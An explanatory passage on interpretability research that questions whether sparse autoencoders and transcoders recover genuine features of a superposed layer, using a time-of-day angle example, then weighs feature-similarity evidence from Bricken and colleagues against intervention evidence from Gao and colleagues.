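According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer with polysemantic neurons approximates a much wider layer with sparse activity. A successful sparse autoencoder or transcoder looks like that wider layer. This resemblance does not prove that it has recovered the wider layer, because training could produce a wide, sparse description even if the original layer did not approximate one.

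Suppose a layer represents the time of day as an angle, using two numbers, so that midnight and noon point in opposite directions. An autoencoder with 24 features could assign one to each hour. Each feature would be active for a narrow range of times and easy to describe, and the reconstruction error would be at most about 13 percent of the vector's length. With 96 features, each could cover a quarter of an hour. The original layer represents a single continuous quantity in both cases, and the number of features depends on the width chosen for the autoencoder.

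Finding similar features in two models doesn't show whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Both models that Bricken and colleagues compared had learned from the same text, so if both represented the time of day as an angle, both autoencoders might divide it into hours. Bricken and colleagues take no position on the question.

Interventions give better evidence. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with a dense one, along with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that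 the dense model contains directions that have the same function as parts of the sparse one, though it may compute them differently.
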